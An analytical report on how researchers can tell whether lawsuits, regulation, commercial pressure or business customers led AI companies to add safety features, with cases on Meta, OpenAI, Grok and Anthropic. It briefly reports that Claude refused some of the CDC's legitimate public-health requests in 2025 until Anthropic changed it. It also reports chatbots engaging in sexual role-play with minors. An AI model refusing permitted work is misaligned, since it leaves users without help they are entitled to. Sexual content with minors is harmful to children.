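An incident may have changed a product even if it doesn't appear in the company's filings. Allmendinger and colleagues list Snap's new safeguards for its chatbot, My AI, among changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, yet they found that Snap leaves the chatbot's risks largely undisclosed. A company has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the threat of a lawsuit makes a crisis alert worth $4 million to Alphabet, for example, the company has a good reason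 to build it, but the sum would hardly matter to its investors.

A company may have other innocent reasons for not mentioning an incident in SEC filings. It may already have discussed the incident in earnings calls, on its website or in press releases outside the filings, none of which Chincholikar and Chawla searched. Many companies don't file at all, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied involved no company registered with the SEC. But silence is evidence against more dramatic claims. If someone argues that an incident threatened a listed company's survival, but the company's filings never mention that kind of risk, then either the threat was smaller than claimed or the company took a serious legal risk by leaving it out.

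New warnings about AI risk are also hard to interpret. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues found that disclosures of many types of risk rose together after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a shared response to the technology. They also cite research on cybersecurity warnings, which became less closely associated with later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure.

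Share prices can show more directly how much investors expect an incident to cost. Researchers estimate what a share would have returned without the incident, given movements in the wider market, and subtract this from the actual return. The sum of these differences over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21% after AI incidents at five US financial firms. With only five firms, one or two collapses could account for most of that average, and results for banks may not apply well to chatbot companies.

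Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, who found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk behind it. Investors may have already priced in the risk, in which case a company that had warned them would face less commercial pressure after an incident. Or companies that disclose more may have milder incidents. Either way, share prices reflect investors' expectations, and managers may have responded to something else.

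### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation should have left. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, which differ in how strongly finding the evidence supports the claim and how strongly failing to find it weakens the claim. Suppose the claim is that a lawsuit led a company to bring forward the launch of a crisis alert from March to the previous October.

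- **Straw in the wind.** The company expresses sorrow about the death in its launch announcement. This is slightly more likely if the suit mattered, but a company might do it anyway.
- **Hoop test.** The managers who moved the date knew about the dispute when they did so. If they didn't, the claim fails. If they did, the claim survives, but everyone at the company may have known.
- **Smoking gun.** The head of product asks engineers in an email to finish the alert before the first court hearing. It would be hard to explain this email if the suit had no effect. But few managers would put such a request in writing, so not finding one means little.
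- **Doubly decisive.** The team kept a complete log of its schedule and recorded the real reason for each change at the time. If the entry for this change names the lawsuit, the claim is almost certainly right, and if the entry gives only some other reason, it is almost certainly wrong.

The table puts invented numbers on these examples, starting from a 50% probability that the lawsuit moved the date.

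| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

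For example, suppose one reader starts with even odds that commercial pressure mattered, then finds a document that is three times as likely to exist if it did as if it did not. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. For a reader who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the same document raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. The two readers could therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether commercial pressure mattered.

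A second document of equal strength would raise the first reader's confidence from 75% to 90%, but only if the two documents were independent. Two sets of notes from the same meeting would raise it less, because they mostly repeat each other.

The strength of a document as evidence also depends on how it was found. Suppose a company hands over 1,000 messages, and each has a 0.2% chance of accidentally suggesting that a lawsuit led to a safety feature, perhaps because of a joke or a careless phrase. Even if the lawsuit changed nothing, there is an 86% chance that at least one message will suggest it did. A lawyer who starts out thinking it 50% likely that the lawsuit led to the feature, then searches all 1,000 messages and finds one that suggests so, should raise that estimate to 54% at most. The same message would be much stronger evidence if someone had drawn it at random.

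### Meta's decisions about minors and AI characters

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that its platforms failed to protect minors from harassment by adults. Internal emails and messages produced in discovery became public on January 26, 2026. Reuters reported in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* that these records indicated chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

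Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* describes a summary from February 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed, but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Exchanges from March 2024 suggested that he also opposed parental controls for the chatbots. In one exchange that Reuters reported, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

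Meta later changed course. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, the company announced parental controls for AI characters in October 2025. In January 2026, about a week before the documents became public, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until the new version was ready.

If the messages are accurate, Meta's staff had proposed parental controls by March 2024 and its leaders had rejected them. It is therefore hard to argue that Meta took until October 2025 to announce the controls simply because nobody had thought of them earlier. Something seems to have changed in between, but the records from early 2024 can't show what. Possible causes include a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in April 2025, which found that Meta's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play with minors, and the Federal Trade Commission's demand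 that September for information from seven major chatbot developers.

New Mexico had already sued Meta when the company's leaders reportedly rejected parental controls, so the filing alone was not enough to change their minds. But the original claims concerned harassment by adults, and the pressure on Meta's chatbot decisions may have grown once the state obtained these messages and the trial approached. Because the lawsuit was already under way, employees also had reason to expect that a court might read their messages, which makes the messages slightly less reliable than documents written before any dispute.

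The suspension in January is weak evidence that the court case influenced Meta. Meta was a party to the case and may have known that the documents were about to become public, with a trial due in February. However, Meta said the suspension fulfilled a promise it had made in October, and the timing fits that explanation too.

The messages themselves also warrant caution, because Zuckerberg wrote none of them and the employee who mentioned a "Mark decision" was repeating what managers had said. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of relying on selective documents. Selection is less of a problem here than in the example of the 1,000 messages, because an explicit reference to a decision by the chief executive is unlikely to be a stray phrase, and the February summary supports the same conclusion. But the selected documents could still omit later discussions or reasons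 for the decision. Meta has the full record and could show what is missing.

New Mexico later won a jury trial against Meta, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law, but that finding doesn't establish why Meta adopted parental controls. The state then asked the court to require age verification, among other changes. The cause of a court-ordered feature would be much easier to establish than the cause of the controls Meta announced in October 2025.

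## How can commercial pressure be told apart from regulation?

A company often adds a safety feature while it faces lawsuits, official inquiries and proposed laws, because one incident can set off all of them within weeks. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, as Kurtenbach reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). California opened an investigation, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the app for X, Musk's social network, from their stores. When X announced limits on January 14, a researcher could have attributed them to any of these events.

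### Three roles for a law

Anyone estimating a lawsuit's effect on a safety feature should hold a law constant only if it would have passed without the lawsuit, because the law is then a rival explanation for the feature. If the lawsuit helped to pass the law, the law is a mediator of the lawsuit's effect.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Imagine 200 companies, each in its own jurisdiction, half of which face a lawsuit.

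| | Companies | Launched the feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, new law | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Lawsuit, no new law | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No lawsuit, new law | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| No lawsuit, no new law | 80 | 16 | 20% |

Of the companies that faced a lawsuit, 52% launched the feature, compared with 28% of the others. This gap disappears when we hold the law constant. Whether or not they faced a lawsuit, 60% of companies under a new law launched the feature, and 20% of the rest did.

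If incidents produced both the suits and the laws, the suits had no effect on launches and the 24-point gap is misleading. But if the companies were otherwise alike and the suits produced the extra laws, the suits raised the launch rate by 24 points. A suit raised the chance of a law by 60 points (from 20% to 80%) and a law raised the chance of a launch by 40 points, so the effect of a suit was 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In that case, holding the law constant would show only whether suits affect launches in any way besides helping to pass laws.

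The table is the same in both cases, so statistics alone can't distinguish them. The bill's history might, for instance if a draft predates the suit or the sponsor cites evidence from the suit. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) describes a letter that families sent to Senate committee leaders just before a committee took up the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children. Families could have written such a letter without suing anyone, so it is better evidence that the harms influenced Congress than that the lawsuits did.

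A company may also launch a feature to stop a law from passing. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that some companies were tightening their rules, possibly to ward off federal regulation, and mentioned the teen safety features that OpenAI announced after a family sued. If the tactic works, a researcher who checks only the laws in force will wrongly conclude that regulation had nothing to do with the feature. A lawsuit that made the law more likely deserves some of the credit for the feature.

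Lobbying records could show why a company added a safety feature, particularly if the company cited the feature as a reason to reject a bill. It would also be telling if the company weakened the feature after the bill failed. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that companies can quietly walk back voluntary child safety features that no longer suit their business.

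### Four tests

Where a company offers a feature is often the easiest thing to check. If it offers the feature only where a law requires it, the law is probably the reason. A worldwide launch is more ambiguous, because the company may have wanted the feature anyway or may find one version cheaper to maintain than two. The cost explanation is weaker when a company can easily limit its compliance to one place. In KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026), state representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's chatbot bill, expects companies to be able to follow the bill's rules in Colorado without changing how they operate nationwide. If Camacho is right, a company that responded with a nationwide change probably had another reason.

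A launch just before a law takes effect is also evidence that the law prompted it. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists effective dates of January 1, 2026 for California's law on companion chatbots and July 1, 2027 for Idaho's chatbot law. But as states pass more laws, coincidences become more likely. If a company launches a certain kind of feature at random times, about once a year, there is an 8% chance that it will launch one in the 30 days before a given date. With five well-separated dates, the chance that it will do so before at least one of them is 34%. A launch long before the date doesn't rule out the law as the cause, since a careful company may comply early.

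A third test is whether companies outside the law's scope adopt the feature too. It should often be usable, because state laws differ in which chatbots they cover. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* identifies three approaches. The broadest, used in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, covers conversational services open to the general public. If exempt companies add a feature as often as covered ones, the law is unlikely to be the main reason. However, exempt companies may be copying competitors or expecting a later law to cover them.

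Another test is whether the feature goes beyond what the law requires. California's law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, follow a protocol for mental health crises and give minors extra protection, such as blocks on sexual content. A company that banned minors would be going further than the law requires. But a company may also do this because it can't comply precisely. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, has argued that Hawaii's chatbot bill could force companies to verify users' ages, although the bill's duties apply only when a company knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor.

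None of these tests detects a feature meant to forestall a law very well. A company with that aim would have reason to act early, in every market, and to do more than existing law requires, but a company responding to its customers might do the same.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

An Italian order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023, but the tests give different results for two of the features that followed. On March 30, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred the company from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

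After a video meeting and two letters from OpenAI, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the terms for suspending the ban. OpenAI had to carry out seven measures, all due by April 30. One was an age gate that would ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away those who gave an age under 18. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023).

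The age gate is easy to attribute to the order, which specified the feature, the country and the deadline. Commercial pressure also played a part, because OpenAI could have obeyed the ban indefinitely by staying out of Italy. The order worked by making access to Italian customers depend on the gate. Regulation and lost business are therefore parts of the same explanation, since the regulation caused the loss.

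The other feature arrived on April 25, when OpenAI began letting users turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of its training data. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, denied that the ban was the reason. She said the setting came from a months-long effort to give users control of their data (Dastin and Tong, 2023, *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*).

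The timing and content of the control suggest that the order may have influenced it. OpenAI released the control five days before the deadline. The order had called for an easily accessible way for users to object to training on their data if the company relied on "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. But this requirement covered only users connecting from Italy, whereas OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced the control for all users. The same post introduced a data export tool and promised a business subscription that would not train on customers' conversations by default. It also described the control as easier to use than an existing opt-out process, so the order can't explain why OpenAI first let users opt out.

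The worldwide launch is only weak evidence for Murati's account, because a simple setting is easy to offer everywhere and France and Spain had also begun inquiries. The ban came only 26 days before the launch, so a months-long project would have started before it. If Murati was right, the ban did not prompt OpenAI to build the control, but it could still have brought the release forward. OpenAI's internal schedule from early March 2023 would show whether it did.

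Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* quotes the Garante's announcement of the ban, which mentions a data breach reported on March 20 that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The breach could have both prompted the regulator to act and given OpenAI a reason to release privacy controls quickly, so it is a possible confounder in any estimate of the ban's effect.

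Another of OpenAI's changes shows that the test of whether a company went beyond the law depends on which law is considered. OpenAI offered users throughout the European Union a new form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. That went further than the Italian order, which covered only people connecting from Italy. But the order was based on an EU regulation, so authorities in other EU countries could have demanded something similar.

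The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the court based its decision almost entirely on a procedural point. The annulment doesn't change the explanation for the age gate, which depends on what OpenAI, in April 2023, expected the regulator to do.

### The limits on Grok's images

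X restricted Grok in stages, first limiting image editing to paying users, but only for requests made in public replies to Grok. TechSpot found that people could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app, and that the separate Grok app had not changed. An image that breaks the law does so wherever Grok makes it, so a limit on public replies looks more like an attempt to reduce embarrassment than to comply with the law, though X may also have started there because it was the quickest feature to restrict.

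The January 14 announcement contained three further measures. X said the Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user. It also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal. Finally, it limited all image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Channels Television's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X called this limit an "extra layer of protection".

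Law is the obvious explanation for the second measure, since X defined the area it covered by what was illegal there. TechSpot names the UK as one of the places covered. The paywall is harder to attribute to any pressure. It may deter abuse by making users easier to identify, but it also gives people a reason to subscribe, so X might have introduced it for the revenue.

X's ban on editing applied worldwide, including in places where the images were legal. The cost of maintaining two versions of a product, the usual reason for a worldwide rule, is a weak explanation here because X introduced a country-by-country block in the same announcement. The company evidently had some reason to go further than existing law required, although it may have been anticipating new laws.

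One possible reason is the threat to X's place in the app stores. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján argued to Apple and Google that X's production of sexual images without consent violated the stores' terms. The senators were public officials, but they asked for a commercial penalty, and X could have lost users if it were removed from the stores, even where it had broken no law. Without evidence of what Apple or Google told X, this is only a plausible motive.

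X announced the measures hours after California opened its investigation, according to The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*. That left little time to design and test new restrictions, and X had already begun limiting Grok. The investigation therefore probably did not prompt X to develop the measures, though it might have affected when X announced them.

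### Lawsuits by public officials

When a state sues a company, litigation and regulation are hard to separate, because the government is enforcing its laws through the courts. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

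Texas then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state relies on consumer protection law and alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

How these suits could change ChatGPT matters more than whether we call them litigation or regulation. Until a court orders a change, a state's suit affects OpenAI much as a private one does, by adding to its expected costs and bad publicity. If OpenAI launched a feature in response to the suit before any such order, it would be responding to commercial pressure, even though the plaintiff is a government.

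The eight suits of October 14 should not count as eight triggers in a timeline, because the states coordinated them, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. On the same day, a legal advocacy group and its partners filed four suits for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them, and a proposed class action over children's data had been filed the day before. Any feature OpenAI launched in November would have followed the state and private suits by almost the same number of days.

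The details of a feature may be more helpful than its date in identifying what prompted it. The states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, so a change to those ratings would suggest a response to the states. Tighter rules on children's data could be a response to either the states or the class action, since both make similar complaints about it.

### Meta's settlement and the White House commitments

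A settlement that requires a feature is unusually strong evidence of why a company introduced it. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states is an example, though it concerns Instagram and Facebook rather than chatbots. A federal judge approved it on August 26, eight days after the trial began. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will by default have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either one.

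PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta's settlement obligations apply only in the states and territories that settled, and that the company has until late February 2027 to make most of the product changes. If the two-hour limit appears in those places shortly before the deadline and nowhere else, ordinary product development will be a very poor explanation. Meta also had a reason not to introduce such a limit voluntarily, since teenagers who spend less time on its apps see fewer advertisements.

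The settlement provides less information about the features Meta already had. Meta (2026) promises to maintain several existing protections, including private accounts by default for teenagers on Instagram. The settlement affects whether Meta can remove these protections, but it can't explain why Meta introduced them. The lawsuit might still have influenced them, because the states sued in October 2023 and Meta launched Teen Accounts, its package of automatic protections, in September 2024. A company can also offer, as a concession, a feature it had already planned, so even new features in a settlement are worth checking against earlier product plans.

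The states' suit may not have been the only pressure on Meta. On August 6, a New Mexico judge had ordered the company to pay $567 million and change how young people use its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. New Mexico's victory may have made Meta more willing to settle, even though the settlement's two-hour limit came from negotiations with the other states.

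Florida had not joined the settlement when the judge approved it, so it is a useful place to apply the geographic test in 2027. If Meta gives teenagers there the two-hour limit without an agreement or law requiring it, the company must have some reason beyond its obligations to the other states, though that reason might only be the convenience of having one system.

The settlement also puts pressure on Meta's competitors. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits, Meta's time limit will tighten to one hour a day for each app. If the states also secure large enough payments from the most profitable of those companies, they could receive about $5 billion more. Limits that a competitor adopts voluntarily count as equivalent limits if an independent auditor certifies them. A future time limit on TikTok could therefore result from the suit against Meta, so TikTok would be a poor example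 of how a company behaves when unaffected by the suit.

Agreements that cover many companies make comparisons harder still. In September 2026, the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI, and Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If OpenAI hires an auditor in December, comparing it with Google won't show whether lawsuits influenced the decision, because Google has made the same promise. Researchers could compare OpenAI with companies outside the agreement, but those may differ in their products and exposure to lawsuits.

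The six companies may not all keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. If some of the six comply and others don't, researchers could compare them, but the companies that complied might have been planning to do the work anyway.

### Companies that help to shape the rules

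Companies also influence what the law requires of them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled an Oregon law but added exceptions favourable to the industry. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

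The similar wording suggests some coordination but doesn't establish who wrote the exceptions. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said Google had been consistent about what it wanted when working with lawmakers on individual provisions, but he had not seen a model bill. Camacho said the Colorado sponsors had worked with technology companies to find rules the companies could reasonably implement.

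If companies persuade legislators to require a safety feature that their products already have, the feature helps cause the law. In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, Google asks for a federal law that would require chatbots to pause and direct users to help when they ask about self-harm. In response to a wrongful death suit that Axios covered, Google said its chatbot, Gemini, had already done something similar by referring the user to a crisis hotline several times. If Congress passed such a law, Google's compliance would be little evidence that the law had changed Google's behavior, though the law might still change what its competitors do.

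Company influence also weakens the four tests. A company that helps to set the effective date can choose one that suits its existing release schedule. If it keeps the requirements modest, its products will seem to go beyond the law. Companies may also win exemptions for products they do not intend to change, which weakens the test of scope. All but one of the six bills exempted chatbots housed within another service, and Transformer noted that this exemption could cover Meta's and Google's chatbots. If exempt chatbots then lacked the required features, the law would look more effective than it was.

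Some of the bills also limited when victims could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. A state that passed a bill with such limits could end up with more safety features and fewer private lawsuits than its neighbours. Anyone who compared the states without reading their laws might conclude that lawsuits discourage companies from adding safety features.

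## Do business customers get safety features built, or just better products?

A company that buys AI for thousands of employees can ask for a safety feature before it signs a contract. These requests rarely make the news, so a timeline of public triggers misses most of them. They can also be hard to distinguish from requests for a better product, because much of what a business means by safety, such as fewer false statements, also makes the software worth paying for.

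### How a request becomes a feature

The buyer's security and legal staff, rather than the employees who will use the product, often set the terms. They send the supplier a security questionnaire about where it stores data, for how long and who can read it, and then negotiate the contract. If buyers keep asking about something the product lacks, the sales staff will start losing deals, or say they are, and press the engineers to add it.

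Government buyers can be even more demanding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for 18 months before clearing it to support classified work. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests.

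Each route leaves a different record inside the supplier.

| Route | Record | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Dated questions from a named buyer | Buyers copy standard lists and ask about things they don't need |
| Contract term | A promised feature, sometimes with a deadline | The supplier may promise what it had already planned |
| Lost deal | A salesperson's note on why the buyer left | A missing feature is a more comfortable excuse than a poor pitch |
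| Feature request | An entry in the product team's list of work | With thousands of requests, some will match any launch |

A contract that names a safety feature and sets a date is the best evidence that a customer's demand led to the feature, provided that no earlier product plan included it. But suppliers keep nearly all such records private, so outsiders mostly rely on surveys of buyers.

### What business leaders say

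The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey. It polled business leaders in several regions and industries, though none in China, in 2024 and again in 2025. When asked about the main obstacles to the full use of AI agents, 62% chose "security and risk concerns", the most common answer, followed by technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty at 38% each. Gaps in the tools and controls for responsible AI, chosen by 36%, are closer to a complaint about missing features.

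The report calls security and risk the primary obstacle for those 62%. However, the shares for all the answers add up to 303%, so respondents chose about three obstacles on average, and the figures don't show how many would have ranked security first.

The survey also asked which AI risks respondents considered relevant to their organisations and which they were actively mitigating.

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
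|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Mitigation takes money and staff time, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what businesses will pay for. They do most about inaccuracy, which is also the risk that most obviously makes a product work badly. They do little about physical safety, the closest item on the list to the harms in the chatbot suits. Suppliers that gave these customers everything they wanted would probably make software more accurate and secure, but add little protection for a teenager in crisis. Even the mitigation figures don't measure demands on suppliers, though, since a business can mitigate inaccuracy by having its own staff check the output.

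Some customer demand comes indirectly from regulation. When organisations were asked what had influenced their decisions on responsible AI, 60% cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), 43% cited the EU AI Act, and only 12% said that none of the listed rules or standards had changed anything. A bank might ask for shorter data retention because its regulator expects it. The supplier could then truthfully say that it had built the feature for a customer, but a researcher would be wrong to treat this as evidence that regulation played no part.

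Incidents seem to explain less, since only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident of their own in 2025, far fewer than the share worried about security. Incidents at other companies may have worried them, but the survey can't show whether they did.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) allows a rough check of executives' predictions. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year. In the 2026 survey, the share reporting an actual reduction was about half that. The two groups of respondents may differ, and the predictions were about jobs rather than safety features. But a buyer who says that a missing feature would end a contract is also predicting what their own organisation will do, and that prediction should be treated with similar caution. Both surveys also involve the same consultancy, which sells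 advice on AI, so they are not independent evidence that businesses worry about AI.

### Why a worry is not a lost sale

Suppose 100 businesses are considering a chatbot and 62 of them call security their top concern. The existing contract satisfies 45 of the 62. Another 13 would like an audit log, a record of what each employee did with the chatbot, but would buy without one. Only four would choose a rival that has one. The log is therefore worth four sales to the supplier, which nobody could work out from the survey figure of 62. If no rival offered a log either, the same 62 businesses would still call security their top concern, but the supplier would lose no sales by lacking one.

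Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. A choice experiment lies somewhere between the two. The researcher shows buyers pairs of invented offers that differ in price, accuracy and safety features, and asks which they would take. Buyers can't ask for everything, so their answers show what they would give up. In a common model, the chance of choosing offer A over offer B is

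1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much more appealing A is than B. Suppose the answers suggest that an audit log adds 0.9 to an offer's appeal and each extra dollar per user per month subtracts 0.06. The log is then worth 0.9 ÷ 0.06, or $15 per user per month. If A has the log and costs $10 more than B, d is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and about 57% of buyers will choose A.

Participants in such an experiment spend no money, and a security officer may answer differently from the finance director who signs the contract. Purchasing records avoid both problems. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI supplier by corporate card or invoice. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) reported that 19.5% of them paid Anthropic in January 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, while 35.9% paid OpenAI. But each purchase is for a whole product, so the totals can't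 show whether Claude's new customers came for its safeguards or its programming skills. To find that out, a researcher would need to know which features each buyer had asked for and which offers it had turned down.

The test results that AI developers publish are another clue to what sells. Stanford HAI compared these results for seven leading models. Most developers reported scores on the standard tests of ability, but most entries for tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities were blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of those tests. Companies also test safety internally, according to the report, and large buyers may see those results in private. Still, if published safety scores won many contracts, more companies would presumably publish them.

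### Features that only some customers get

AI companies commonly sell businesses protections that their consumer plans lack or leave switched off, such as audit logs, control over how long the company keeps conversations, and a promise not to train models on them by default. When OpenAI introduced its chat-history control in 2023, consumers had to turn training off themselves, while the planned business subscription would have it off by default. OpenAI evidently knew how to offer the stronger protection, so it chose not to make it the default for consumers.

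Some of these features are of no use to consumers, since someone who uses a chatbot alone at home has no employees to audit. Bargaining power may explain others, because a business with 10,000 users can insist on terms that one person can't. Policies on data retention and on training models with user data are better tests of that explanation, because consumers have private conversations too.

Price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who are willing to pay more, could also produce the gap. For example, 1,000 business users might be willing to pay up to $60 a month for a chatbot with an audit log but only $20 without one, while 9,000 individuals would pay $20 either way. If the supplier includes the log in a single $20 plan, it takes in $200,000 a month. If it sells a $20 plan without the log and a $50 plan with it, the businesses choose the $50 plan and the total rises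 to $230,000. The supplier earns the extra $30,000 by leaving the log out of the cheaper plan, even though including it might cost almost nothing. Business demand does give the supplier a reason to build the log in this case, but the cheaper plan lacks it because of a pricing decision rather than any difference in risk.

Data-protection law is a third possible explanation. Under the GDPR, a business that passes personal data to a supplier generally stays responsible for that data, and its contract must limit what the supplier does with it. A consumer chatting about their own life has no such contract to negotiate. The law could therefore create a gap between the plans even if business buyers cared no more about privacy than anyone else. It would be a weaker explanation if American firms with no European customers had insisted on the same terms before the GDPR took effect, but we can't make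 that comparison for generative chatbots because they came after the regulation.

Business customers can also get fewer safeguards than consumers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, a version for national security users, has only a monitor that assigns risk scores. Anthropic can't see these scores, and they can't affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

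In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the opposite problem when the commercial version it was using refused some of its requests. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The request, the response and the reason are all on record and undisputed, so this case documents a customer changing a safeguard better than any survey could. But the agency wanted fewer refusals. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so the change may have made the product better without making it noticeably less safe.

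### When the better product is also the safer one

Product quality is a confounder whenever an improvement that would have happened anyway also reduces harm. A model that makes fewer false statements is safer for a patient and more useful to a law firm. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also more likely to follow an instruction to suggest a crisis line. Both improvements are commercially worthwhile even without a scandal.

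GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than its predecessor, GPT-4o, according to OpenAI. OpenAI would surely have released a new general model even if no user had ever been in crisis. GPT-5 came out before the parents' suit of August 26, so the suit can't have prompted it. Part of the improvement may have come from work aimed at emergencies, which earlier incidents could have prompted. Another part may have come from a new training method that teaches the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. To separate these effects from those of a generally better model, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the safety work.

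A later feature, safety summaries, is much easier to isolate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced these short factual notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and consults them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model that May, safe-response performance improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

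These percentages can't be compared directly with the 25% for GPT-5, because that figure is a reduction in bad responses and the later ones are increases in good responses. If 20% of a model's responses are bad, cutting that by a quarter leaves 15%, so the share of good responses rises from 80% to 85%, an improvement of only about 6%. A model can improve its safe responses by 39% only if it began at about 72% or lower, because 72% × 1.39 is about 100%. For a 52% improvement, it must have begun below 66%. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so these limits don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

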